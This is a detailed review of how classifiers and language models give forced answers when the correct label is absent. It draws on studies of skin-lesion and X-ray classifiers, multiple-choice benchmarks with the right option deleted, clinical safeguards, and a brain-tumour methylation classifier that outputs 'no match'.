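### Labels that take up more space

In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) connect region size with class frequency. They tested three detectors using a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had 100 times as many training images as the smallest. All three tended to flag images of rare classes as unknown, and the unknown images they missed tended to get the labels of common classes. Liu and colleagues attribute both mistakes to the common classes having much larger regions.

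The round clusters A and B from the discussion of reject rules, centred at (0, 0) and (4, 0), show why a common class gets more space. If A is 100 times as common as B, the best boundary moves from x = 2 to 2 + (log 100)/4 = 3.15. If members of an absent class were spread evenly along the line between the two centres, the classifier would label 79% of them A, compared with 50% when A and B are equally common.

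Liu and colleagues' counts therefore fit a default as well as they fit region size, because both favour common classes. The two explanations differ only when something other than frequency makes a region large, such as variety among a class's examples. If A and B are equally common but B is twice as spread out, B gets all the distant space because its bell curve falls off more slowly.

In tests by Somepalli and colleagues, each CIFAR-10 network gave one or two labels to nearly all random noise. This is some evidence that a label can have a large region even when all classes are equally common. Frequency can't explain the choice of label, and neither can any obvious similarity, since the noise resembles none of the classes. The label could still be a kind of default, because if the noise leaves the labels nearly tied, a tiny difference between a network's constants would decide every case.

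### Moles in the skin-lesion contest

The 2019 skin-lesion contest allows a test of the default because its training classes differed so much in size. *AI Techniques of Dermoscopy Image Analysis* gives the counts, including 12,875 moles among 25,331 images. The table compares each class's share of the training images with how often the 25 highest-ranked algorithms gave its label to diseases they weren't trained on. The shares are calculated from those counts, and the label frequencies come from Combalia and colleagues.

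| Class | Share of training images | Share of labels on untrained diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Mole | 50.8% | 8% |
| Melanoma | 17.9% | 8% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 13.1% | 32% |
| Benign keratosis | 10.4% | 9% |
| Actinic keratosis | 3.4% | 15% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2.5% | 7% |
| Vascular lesion | 1.0% | 4% |
| Dermatofibroma | 0.9% | 6% |

The other 11% of the labels were "None of the others". If the algorithms had defaulted to the class frequencies, "mole" would have been by far the most common label. Instead, they chose basal cell carcinoma four times as often as "mole", though it had about a quarter as many training images.

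But this doesn't rule out a default, because some entrants balanced their losses. *Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data* (Gessert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning entry, which weighted each class by the total number of images divided by the number in that class. On the contest's counts, a mole gets a weight of about 2 and a dermatofibroma about 106. With these weights, the best constant guess gives equal probability to every class, including moles. The contest's score also weighted classes equally, so other teams had good reason to balance their losses.

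A default towards an even split doesn't explain why basal cell carcinoma got 32% of the labels and vascular lesions 4% either. The most common label also differed between scars (basal cell carcinoma) and normal variants (melanoma). A constant guess would favour the same label for both groups, and so would region size if its effect didn't depend on the input. Similarity in colour fits better, though region size may still have contributed to the averages, because a balanced loss also enlarges the regions of rare classes such as actinic keratosis.

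A network may match images to labels using features a doctor would not look at. Gessert and colleagues trained the ninth label on 353 pictures from the web that lacked the patient's age and sex and the position of the lesion. When they added this information to the model, its AUROC for the ninth class fell from 0.775 to 0.612, and it labelled none of the test images from that class correctly. They think the network had learned to associate the ninth label with missing patient data. If so, an eczema patient with a complete record would not have resembled the ninth class to the network, whatever the skin looked like.

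### Class frequencies in the FDA study

The FDA study gives a second test, because the appendix by Burgon and colleagues lists the number of patients in each subgroup. These shares are calculated from that list. The larger trial is the one that included Black and white patients of all ages.

| Task | Preferred label | Its share in the main study (3,728 patients) | Its share in the larger trial (11,208 patients) |
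|---|---|---|---|
| Age | "60s" | 61.1% | not tested |
| Race | "white" | 53.1% | 56.1% |
| Sex | "female" | 50.1% | 51.0% |
| COVID status | "negative" | 42.1% | 45.4% |

The preferred label is the more common one for age, race and sex, although for sex the difference is only eight patients in the main study. For COVID status, the preferred label is the less common one in both trials, so frequency alone cannot explain which labels are preferred.

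The shares describe the training data only if the team kept the natural proportions. The paper says that each subgroup was "equally represented in each partition", which could mean that every partition had the same proportion of each subgroup or that every subgroup contributed the same number of patients. With equal numbers, each label would have made up half of the training data, and a default based on frequency would favor neither label in any task.

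The thresholds further weaken the argument for a default because they balanced the two error rates. In the simplest case, with two equally spread clusters, the error rates balance halfway between the centres, where the probability of "60s" equals its share of the training data. An input that reverted fully to the constant would then land on the threshold, and the classifier would favour neither label.

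One version of the default could still explain the "negative" label. Kang and colleagues showed for a simplified two-label network that the final constant depends on the labels of the training examples closest to the boundary, not on the whole training set. If most of the patients near the boundary were COVID negative, the constant could favour "negative" even though COVID-negative patients were a minority overall. Checking this would require the trained networks and their training scores.

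Region size predicts the preferred labels better but explains less, because the measurement doesn't show why a region is large. One possible cause is variety within the class. COVID-negative patients, for example, may include both healthy people and people with other lung diseases, so their X-rays could differ more from one another than those of positive patients.

The race result doesn't separate the effect of region size from that of similarity, because the X-rays of patients of the withheld races may have looked to the network more like those of white patients than those of Black patients. The age results are more informative. Similarity decided most of the labels for the youngest and oldest patients, and even the labels for patients in their 50s leaned only slightly towards "60s". This suggests region size matters mainly when similarity doesn't favour either label.

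### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment with the age model could vary frequency and region size separately. Age measures similarity independently of the model. The task also has only two labels, as the FDA's software for measuring regions requires.

The researchers would train some networks on four patients in their 60s for every patient in their 40s, and others on the reverse ratio. They would repeat both with a class-balanced loss. Each version would need perhaps 50 copies with different random starts, and they would keep the copies separate instead of averaging them. They should use the label with the higher probability, because a threshold that balances the errors could hide a default label.

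They would then measure each copy's regions and test it on original and increasingly blurred X-rays from patients under 40, in their 50s, and 70 or over. Blur is a better choice than speckled noise, which the face network may have responded to as if it were wrinkles.

The explanations predict different results:

- If similarity decides, patients aged 70 and over should get "60s" and those under 40 should get "40s" in every version, whichever group was more common in training.
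- If networks revert to a default, blurring should push all three groups towards the more common label. The direction should reverse when the ratio is reversed, and the effect should largely disappear with a balanced loss.
- If region size matters, copies with a larger "60s" region should give that label to more of the patients in their 50s than other copies trained on the same data. Neither class frequency nor the patients' ages could cause this difference, because both are the same for every copy.

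All the FDA models started from the same pretrained network, which may be why their preferred classes were so consistent. The copies should therefore start from several separately pretrained networks, because otherwise their regions may differ too little for the comparison to work.

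## 2024 to 2026: language models offered lists without the right answer

The networks in these experiments had their labels built in. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, instead gets its labels from the prompt, the text a user gives it. A bank can put a customer's message and a list of 77 topics in the prompt and ask which topic fits, without training anything.

A language model also ends in a softmax, but one that covers its whole vocabulary of many thousands of word pieces, or tokens. It writes its response one token at a time. The letters A, B, C and D are only four of those tokens, so if the right answer is missing from a list, the model can write that none of the options is right, or supply the answer itself. If it picks a wrong option anyway, the forced answer is a behaviour and not a limit of the output layer. (A developer can bring the limit back with software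 that blocks every token except the listed labels.)

### Deleting the right label

In *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed*, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested language models on three tasks after deleting the right label from the options. The first has 1,000 four-option questions about stories for primary-school children. The second has 1,000 messages to a bank, which share a list of 77 intents, such as "lost or stolen card". In the third, the model reads part of a research paper and chooses which of four equations belongs in a gap.

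The models were tested with three prompts after the correct label was deleted from the list. The first listed "none-of-them" as an option, the second mentioned it only in the instructions, and the third gave no hint that the correct label might be missing. People graded the responses to the third prompt, accepting either a statement that no option was right or a right answer from outside the list. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

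| Task and respondent | Right label listed | Deleted, "none" as an option | Deleted, "none" in the instructions | Deleted, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, GPT-4o | 98.7 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 41.3 |
| Stories, Claude 3 Opus | 98.3 | 49.8 | 62.2 | 60.3 |
| Stories, people | 100 | 96 | 97 | 93 |
| Banking, GPT-4o | 69.4 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Equations, GPT-4o | 44.7 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

The story questions give the clearest result. GPT-4o could find nearly every answer in the text, but without a hint it picked a wrong option or gave some other wrong response more than half the time. The four people who took the test had little trouble.

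Answers from outside the list were sometimes hard to score. In one example, the correct answer, "Rick", had been deleted, leaving Bob, James and Stephanie. Some responses added a fourth option, "D. Rick", but others wrote "C. Rick", reusing Stephanie's letter. Software that reads only the letter would record "C. Rick" as "Stephanie".

The banking result looks far worse than the story result, but even without the official label, a list of 77 intents may still contain a reasonable one. For the message "An unauthorized payment is in my app", the official label is presumably "card payment not recognised". Without it, "lost or stolen card" is a defensible choice and might get the customer to the right team. Xu and colleagues describe no check for other reasonable labels in the banking task, though in the equation task people removed items in which a second equation might be right.

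This objection could explain a score of 1.8% only if nearly every message had a defensible second label, which seems unlikely. GPT-4o also did about as badly on the equations, where people had screened the options. But even when the right equation was listed, GPT-4o chose it less than half the time, so many of its later mistakes could come from not knowing the answer. The banking score is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o rarely answered outside the list, but weaker evidence of how often it should have.

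### Choosing the least incorrect option

*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) suggests why a model can find the right answer when it is listed but fail to notice when it is missing. The model may pick whichever option seems least wrong, without judging the others to be false. A question with one right answer requires only this comparison, just as softmax loss requires only that the right label's logit exceed the others.

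One test used only multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly whatever the order of the options, and turned each option into a separate yes-or-no question. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, GPT-4o accepted 95% of the right options but rejected only 73% of the wrong ones. Llama 3 70B, an open model, accepted 97% of the right options but rejected only 42% of the wrong ones.

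When the researchers replaced the right option in four-option questions with "None of the above", GPT-4o chose it 60% of the time. To do so, it had to reject three wrong options. If it rejected each with a probability of 0.73, independently of the others, it would reject all three 39% of the time, so its mistakes probably cluster in the same questions. The researchers also replaced the right option with meaningless characters and told the model that it could respond "no answer". GPT-4o did so in about 60% of cases.

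These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the questions tested recall, which takes little reasoning. In mathematics, a model can calculate the answer without looking at the options.

### Mathematics questions with a penalty for wrong picks

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, started with 1,237 ten-option mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Deleting the official answer to a question can leave another correct option in the list. In a question about a zoo with 15 toucans and 60 parrots, the official answer was the ratio "1:04", but "15:60" was also an option. Using ChatGPT and Gemini to help screen the questions, the researchers dropped 72 where another option might be right and 47 where the official answer was doubtful, leaving 1,118.

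Each model answered the original questions three times, then three more times with the right option deleted. The prompt included instructions to reason step by step and to output "ABSTAIN" if none of the choices was correct. The stated scoring was 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

A model might pick a wrong option only because it could not answer the original question. The last column of the table therefore covers only the questions that the model answered correctly in all three original runs. All figures are percentages.

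| Model | Correct with the answer listed | Wrong pick after deletion, all questions | Wrong pick after deletion, reliably solved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4 | 11.0 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 | 98.3 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.5 | 16.2 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1 | 18.9 | 15.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 20.7 | 19.4 |
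| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3 | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1 | 52.2 | 45.5 |

GPT-5 reliably solved 1,080 questions, so 10.2% means about 110 wrong picks in each run, on problems it had just solved three times. Accuracy on the original questions is a poor guide to how often a model picks a wrong option when the right one is missing. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5 picked a wrong option about twice as often.

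Screening out the doubtful questions, a tenth of the 1,237, cut GPT-5's rate of wrong picks by a third, from 17.5% to 11.6%. This strengthens the objection about the banking intents. Some doubtful questions may remain, which would inflate the rates measured after screening.

Changing the penalty hardly mattered. On reliably solved questions, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 13.1% of the time with a penalty of 0.5, 12.8% with a penalty of 1 and 13.2% with a penalty of 2. This is less surprising than it may seem. If an option has probability p of being right and the penalty is c, picking it has a positive expected score when

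4p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (4 + c)

This is Chow's rule with different losses. The three penalties put the threshold at 0.11, 0.20 and 0.33. A model should abstain at all three if it gives every remaining option a probability near zero, and should pick a wrong option at all three if it gives that option a fairly high probability. A penalty of 100 would raise the threshold to 0.96 and be a much stronger test of whether models respond to the penalty for a mistake.

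The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. When the prompt gave only the scores and left the decision to the model, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it had reliably solved. Telling the model to abstain if unsure made little difference (32.5%), but telling it to abstain if no choice was correct cut the rate to 9.1%. All six models in this comparison did best with the last wording. A model that has just solved a problem may not be "unsure", so the second instruction doesn't clearly apply.

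The results cover only a few models and settings. GPT-5 ran with low reasoning effort and might have done better with more. Qwen3-8B failed to finish 21% of its responses within the length limit, and Kim and Jung excluded these, so its low rate of choosing wrong options may be an underestimate. They also tested two models on 340 questions from a range of subjects. GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option on 42.2% of those it had reliably solved, more than three times its rate in mathematics. These questions also had fewer options, which may explain part of the difference.

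### Results on newer models

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested more recent models. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used reading questions about long articles, deleted the right answers to two questions in every five, and compared three formats. The first put the options for all five questions into a single list and allowed the response "none". The second kept the questions separate and allowed "none" in the instructions. The third printed "none of these" as an option.

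| Model | Wrong picks, shared list | Wrong picks, "none" in the instructions | Wrong picks, "none" as an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 30.0% | 24.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7% | 57.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3% | 77.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.8% | 97.5% | 45.7% |

Qwen3-8B almost never wrote "none" when it was allowed to, but when "none of these" was a listed option, it chose it in more than half of the cases where that was right and in 19% of the cases where a right answer was available. It could therefore tell the two situations apart to some extent, but its responses showed this only when the list included that option. The same option made Gemini 3.8 Flash miss 18% of the questions that did have an answer.

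The models might do better in normal use, because Eltahir and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could. Even the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did worse on harder material. With the shared list, it picked a wrong option for 17% of the unanswerable questions about articles and 38% of those on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 questions about specific findings in Arctic research, each with the option "I abstain from answering". They also made a second version of each question, in which they replaced the right answer with another wrong one. Eight models, set to high reasoning effort, answered each version three times.

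| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer replaced |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Astra abstained on most questions that did have a right answer, so its result in the second column doesn't show that it detects missing answers well. Across all eight models, replacing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear only for Astra and Fable 5.1.

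A model that can't recall a finding can't tell that it is missing from the list. Abstaining is then sensible in both versions of the question, although the benchmark counts it as a mistake when the right answer is listed. But ignorance does not explain all of the results. The published rates imply that when the right answer was listed, Astra chose it for about 34% of the questions, chose a wrong one for about 3% and abstained on the rest. After the right answer was replaced, Astra chose a wrong one for about 26%. If its other responses stayed the same, it switched to a wrong option on about two thirds of the questions it had answered correctly.

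That is far above the 10% for GPT-5 in mathematics. One possible reason is the option's wording, which doesn't suggest that all the answers might be wrong. Another is that some answers marked wrong may be right, since language models wrote and checked the questions and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

### Medical questions

Medical questions often ask for the best next step, and if that step is not on the list, the second best may become a reasonable answer. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers". To deal with this problem, they had a clinician check every question and kept the 68 for which the clinician confirmed that the new option was correct.

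All six models lost accuracy on those 68 questions. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 63 correct answers to 57. OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, fell from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 55 to 29. With so few questions, the exact sizes of these losses are uncertain, and the 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's loss runs from 3 to 19 percentage points.

Bedi and colleagues take the losses as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning through the medicine. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* argues similarly for the same replacement in a physics exam, because it removes a familiar answer and requires the model to rule out every other option. But a model could also reason correctly about a patient and still be reluctant to choose "None of the other answers". The mathematics results show this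 can happen, since the models there had repeatedly solved the same problems. A doctor therefore cannot tell from a lower score alone whether the model reasoned badly or was reluctant to choose that option.

### Photographs and video

In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can recognize that the right option is missing. They called this task "absent answer detection". Their test has 820 questions, and a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly when the right option is present and declines when it is absent, wherever the options appear in the list.

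GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model for images, answered 80.0% of the ordinary questions correctly, but without a hint it earned credit for only 49.0% of the pairs. An instruction to choose "None of the above" if all options were incorrect raised its score on the pairs to 56.1%. The same instruction raised the score of LLaVA-1.5, an open model, from 0.6% to 37.1%. The test is still in use, for instance in *Dr. No* (2026), which tries to make models abstain by adjusting their internal features.

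Video models show the same behaviour. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, deleted the right answers from questions about video clips. Without a hint that the answer might be missing, none of the 11 models in their main test detected more than 2.4% of the missing answers. With "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it 8% to 41% of the time. Most were small open models, and the strongest in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 61% on a second set of clips.

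Questions about the order and timing of events were especially hard for most of the open models. The wrong options in these questions were also closer in meaning to the deleted answer, with an average similarity of 0.78 on one measure, compared with 0.66 for other questions. A close substitute makes a forced answer more likely, as with photographs of unlisted species.

Giving the models more frames from each clip made them more accurate on ordinary questions but less likely to detect a missing answer, whereas accuracy and detection mostly rose together for the image classifiers described earlier. When Gemma 3 12B could respond "none", it detected 24.5% of the missing answers with 8 frames and 18.4% with 16. Adding eight copies of the last frame to the original 8 lowered the figure only to 23.3%, so the extra content seems to matter more than the extra length. More frames may supply more details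 that match a wrong option.

Eltahir and colleagues also tested expert-level questions with medical images, the closest case to the FDA's X-rays, again deleting the right answers from a shared list. Nine open vision models picked a wrong option for 96% to 100% of the unanswerable questions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for 54%. The nine open models had been right on only 23% to 43% of the ordinary five-option questions, so in many cases they probably could not have identified the right answer even if it had been listed. The result is therefore weak evidence about why they chose a listed option, but such errors would still matter to a hospital that might use one of these models to choose from a list of diagnoses.

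### Following instructions

The simplest explanation for a forced answer is that the prompt required one. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple sums, each with two wrong answers, and the instruction "Respond solely with A or B". A response counted as a success if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct sum. GPT-4o solved every sum when the right answer was listed, but never succeeded when both answers were wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 0.1% of those cases, and in 99% when also told that the right answer might not be listed.

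The models also rejected the options more often when the researchers removed the instruction to respond with a letter. In another version, the options were random nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku always picked one, while Llama 3.1 405B never did. The first two models' choices are hard to explain as a failure to detect that the options were wrong.

If obedience is the cause, training a model to follow instructions should make things worse. Góral and colleagues compared versions of the same models at different stages of training. A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then usually tune it on examples of instructions and responses, and often train it further on people's preferences between responses. These are the percentages of successes on the sums, without a warning:

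| Model | Base | Tuned on instructions | Trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 99 | not tested | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80 | not tested | 39 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 92 | 12 | 100 |

The first two rows and the fall from 92% to 12% fit the explanation. The recovery to 100% suggests that further training can undo the damage, depending on what it rewards. The base models' high scores may reflect failure to follow instructions more than good judgement, because a base model that ignores "Respond solely with A or B" and writes the sum counts as a success.

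In the main mathematics test, Kim and Jung told the models to abstain if no choice was correct. Models that picked a wrong option broke that instruction, so obedience can't explain their picks.

### Habits from tests

Models may also have learned that a multiple-choice question always has a right answer. Two published responses by GPT-5-mini fit this explanation well. In one, the model had to sum an infinite series and correctly got about 1.58198. It chose 1.581 from the original list. When that option was removed, it calculated the same value, noted that 1.618 was the closest choice and picked it.

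Picking the closest value is usually good exam technique, because printed answers are often rounded. The official answer was slightly off, since 1.58198 rounds to 1.582, so a model that rejected every inexact match would have rejected the right option too.

In the other response, the model found that the answer to a problem about graphs was 3, which was not on the list. It then recalled a related problem whose answer is 6, concluded that this must be the intended problem and chose 6. This would be a reasonable guess on a misprinted exam, but it's a bad way to label a customer's message or an X-ray, because no examiner has made sure that the right answer is on the list.

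Some people also choose an answer when none of the options is right. Góral and colleagues gave 50 volunteers 27 ordinary questions and 3 with no right answer. The volunteers spotted 2.02 of the 3 on average, but 14 spotted none, so the other 36 spotted nearly all of them. The researchers suggest that people with this habit may pass it on to models when they rate responses for training. In a sample of 50 examples from one widely used set of preference data, they found that over 40% of the preferred answers were incorrect. That shows poor data quality, but not that these errors teach models to choose from invalid lists. None of these studies compared otherwise identical models trained with and without multiple-choice questions, which would directly test whether such questions teach the habit.

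### Failing to check each option

If a model never checks whether its chosen option is true, that would explain why it picks a wrong one without any need for obedience or habit. The yes-or-no tests by Wang and colleagues suggest this explanation, since even models that always found the right option accepted many wrong options when these were presented separately.

In the video study, Wang and colleagues told two models to compare every option with the clip before answering. When the right answer was missing, one of them, Qwen3-VL, then chose "None of the above" 48.2% of the time, up from 17.4%. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 67.0% to 63.9%, and its average response grew from about 8 tokens to 1,057. When the prompt did not mention that an answer might be missing, the model still detected the missing answer only 4.4% of the time.

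In the mathematics test, asking for an answer without an explanation raised the rate of wrong picks on questions the model reliably solved from 13.6% to 69.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and from 27.6% to 58.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. The rate barely changed for GPT-5-mini (12.8% and 13.4%), presumably because that model reasons before it responds either way.

GPT-5-mini's remaining errors include the series and the graph problem, where its written reasoning had already established that the right value was not listed. More checking would not have prevented those errors. Developers need to know how many forced answers follow reasoning that identified the missing answer, and how many follow reasoning that did not. Kim and Jung collected written reasoning for thousands of responses. Counting how often that reasoning mentions the missing answer before a wrong pick would give a first estimate.

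## 2022 to 2026: rules and practice for use outside the intended scope

Unlike a language model, a medical image classifier with a fixed label set can't be given a prompt warning that the right answer may be missing, so its maker needs other ways to handle patients whose true class is not in the set. The first is to state what the device is for.

### Limits a clinic can check and limits it cannot

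Regulators call a medical device's stated scope its intended use or intended purpose. The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), describes intended purpose in *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* as the maker's official claims about what the device does, who should use it, in which clinical setting, and how its output should influence decisions. The maker has to show that the device is safe and works for that purpose. A doctor may still use it for something else, which is called off-label use, but the maker's evidence may not apply.

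Some limits are easy to enforce, such as restricting a skin classifier to adults, because the software can check the patient's date of birth. Excluding unlisted diseases is harder because doctors use the classifier when they aren't sure what a lesion is. If the instructions restricted it to the eight diseases it can name, a doctor would have to diagnose the lesion first, perhaps with a biopsy, and would then have no use for the classifier. The age model is the extreme case, since anyone who can check that a patient is in their 40s or 60s already knows the patient's age group.

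Makers therefore have to define eligible patients by what a doctor can see, such as "a lesion that could be skin cancer". A scar that looks like a carcinoma fits this description. A doctor who photographs such a scar is using the device as intended and still gets a forced answer, so rules against misuse do not cover this case.

### A clinic with 50 lesions of untrained types

Suppose a clinic's classifier labels each lesion as one of eight skin diseases, and the clinic biopsies every lesion labeled as a cancer. For lesion types in its training data, the classifier flags 90% of cancers and labels 90% of harmless lesions as harmless. For harmless lesions of other types, assume that it predicts a cancer 47% of the time, as the leading algorithms in the 2019 skin-lesion contest did for diseases absent from their training data.

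| Lesions | Number | Flagged as cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers of trained types | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless, trained types | 850 | 85 |
| Harmless, untrained types | 50 | 23.5 |

Including the last row lowers the share of alarms that are real from 51% (90 of 175) to 45% (90 of 198.5). The extra lesions make up 5% of the total but cause 22% of the false alarms.

The clinic could easily overlook this because the share of all 900 harmless lesions that the classifier clears falls only from 90% to 88%. The maker would not see any drop if its test set contained only the lesion types the classifier was trained on.

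A wrong label doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. If the classifier calls a scar a mole, the patient still correctly avoids a biopsy. But some lesions of types the classifier wasn't trained on may be rare cancers. If five of the 50 were rare cancers, and the classifier flagged 47% of them too, it would miss two or three of the five, compared with one in ten of the cancers it was trained on. The 47% comes mostly from harmless lesions, so the rate for rare cancers could be quite different. These misses would not show up among the alarms and would probably do more harm than the extra biopsies.

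### What each safeguard catches and costs

| Safeguard | What it can catch | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Entry check on age or body part | Patients outside a stated limit | Cannot see an unlisted diagnosis |
| "No match" output | Inputs unlike every listed class | Withholds correct labels too |
| "Other" class | Diseases like its training examples | Absorbs some listed diseases |
| Wider label list | The diseases added | Needs confirmed examples of each |
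| Published table of forced answers | Nothing by itself, but it helps doctors interpret a label | Covers only the diseases tested |
| Human review | Diseases the reviewer recognises | Takes time, and reviewers may defer to the label |

Entry checks take little effort and are worth having, but in this clinic they would catch none of the 50 lesions. They also depend on correct records. A check that reads only the tag will accept a knee X-ray wrongly tagged "chest", although a detector that examines the image can catch nearly all such mistakes.

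A "no match" output is only as useful as the detector that triggers it. Suppose the detector withholds the label from 30% of lesions with diseases the model wasn't trained on and from 5% of the others. Of the roughly 63 lesions left unlabeled, about 48 would have a diagnosis on the list, including five cancers that a doctor would have to find without the model's help. The share of alarms that are real would rise only from 45% to 47%. If the detector caught 90% of the first group and still withheld labels from 5% of the others, the share would return to 51%. For diseases that resemble the listed ones, the detectors tested so far usually perform closer to the 30% case.

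Most of the cases a classifier labels "other" can be diseases on its list. In the skin contest, the leading algorithms gave that label to 11% of lesions from untrained classes and an average of 5% from the eight trained classes. At those rates, about 48 of the 53 lesions labelled "other" in the clinic would have a listed diagnosis. Most real patients have moles, for which the rate was only 1.8%. Even if that rate applied to every trained class, three quarters of the lesions labelled "other" would still have a listed diagnosis.

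Adding a label for a disease removes the cause of the error for that disease. If new labels covered 30 of the 50 lesions and the classifier then cleared 90% of those, 48% of alarms would be real, assuming no loss of accuracy on the original eight diseases. In the US, the maker may also need FDA's permission to add labels. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers changes to AI devices that the agency agrees to in advance, but a label for a new disease could change the intended use and so require a new application.

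A published table changes how much weight a doctor gives a result without changing the classifier. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of basal cell carcinomas, 44% of scars and 12% of skin infections as "basal cell carcinoma". If the doctor is deciding between a carcinoma and a scar, the label only roughly doubles the odds of carcinoma (90/44). If the alternative is an infection, it multiplies them by 7.5 (90/12). Without the table, the doctor can't tell that the label is weak evidence in the first case and fairly strong evidence in the second.

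Human review is the only safeguard in the table that draws on knowledge of diseases outside the label set, although in the skin contest dermatologists put only about a quarter of the untrained images in the right class. A doctor who checks only the alarms will also miss any rare cancer that the classifier called harmless. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system over one's own judgement, and of fatigue from constant checking. Doctors could guard against automation bias by recording their own diagnosis before they see the label, but this would use up some of the time the software was meant to save.

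### "No match" in brain-tumour diagnosis

Neuropathologists use a classifier that often gives no answer. It identifies brain tumours from DNA methylation, chemical marks on DNA that depend on the type of cell a tumour came from and how the tumour developed. A group in Heidelberg put the first version online in 2016, and by October 2024 users had analysed more than 160,000 samples on the site. *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification* (Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, 12.8, which has 184 subclasses, compared with 91 classes in version 11.

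The classifier combines many decision trees and converts their votes into probabilities that sum to one. With so many labels, it can spread the probability for an unfamiliar tumour thinly, so a threshold can reject the result more easily than in a two-label model. Sill and colleagues recommend accepting a result only if its score is at least 0.9. They apply this threshold to families of related subclasses, adding up the scores of each family's members. If three subclasses of one family score 0.50, 0.30 and 0.12, none reaches the threshold alone, but the family scores 0.92 and the pathologist can report the family.

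Pathologists using version 11 often treated a score below 0.3 as "no match" and one of 0.84 or more as a clear match. At a university hospital in Hamburg, 1,481 tumours from 2018 to 2021 came out as follows:

| Score | Tumours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 or more | 1,221 | 82% |
| 0.3 to 0.84 | 191 | 13% |
| Below 0.3 ("no match") | 69 | 5% |

A tumour can score low even when the classifier has a label for its class. The most common diagnosis under the microscope in the "no match" group was a type of glioblastoma, with 22 cases, even though version 11 had labels for glioblastoma. Samples were more likely to get no match if they contained less tumour tissue or came from a tumour that had returned after radiotherapy. When the hospital ran the 69 samples through version 12.8, 46 got a diagnosis, but only six of those scored above 0.84.

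Withholding a label also delayed treatment. The median time from surgery to a treatment decision was 17 days in the "no match" group and 9 days in the middle group. Patients with unmatched glioblastomas started further treatment after a median of 38.5 days, about ten days later than other glioblastoma patients. They also died sooner, at a median of 12 months, compared with 18 in the middle group and 16 for clearly matched tumours. The delay may have contributed to the earlier deaths, but these tumours also differed genetically, so the comparison can't show how much.

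Many samples that users uploaded fitted none of the 91 classes, and Sill's group later looked for clusters among them. When a cluster also had distinctive mutations or a distinctive clinical course, it could become a new class. If the classifier had given all these tumours a confident label, the group would have had much more trouble finding them.

Sill and colleagues measured the improvement on 97,213 tumours that version 12.8 labelled with a score of at least 0.7. Version 11 reached that score for only 82% of them. But this comparison favours version 12.8, because it leaves out every tumour that version could not label and includes the samples that version was trained on. New labels also do not account for all the gains, since about 4,100 of the roughly 17,500 tumours that only version 12.8 could place were glioblastomas or astrocytomas of long-established types.

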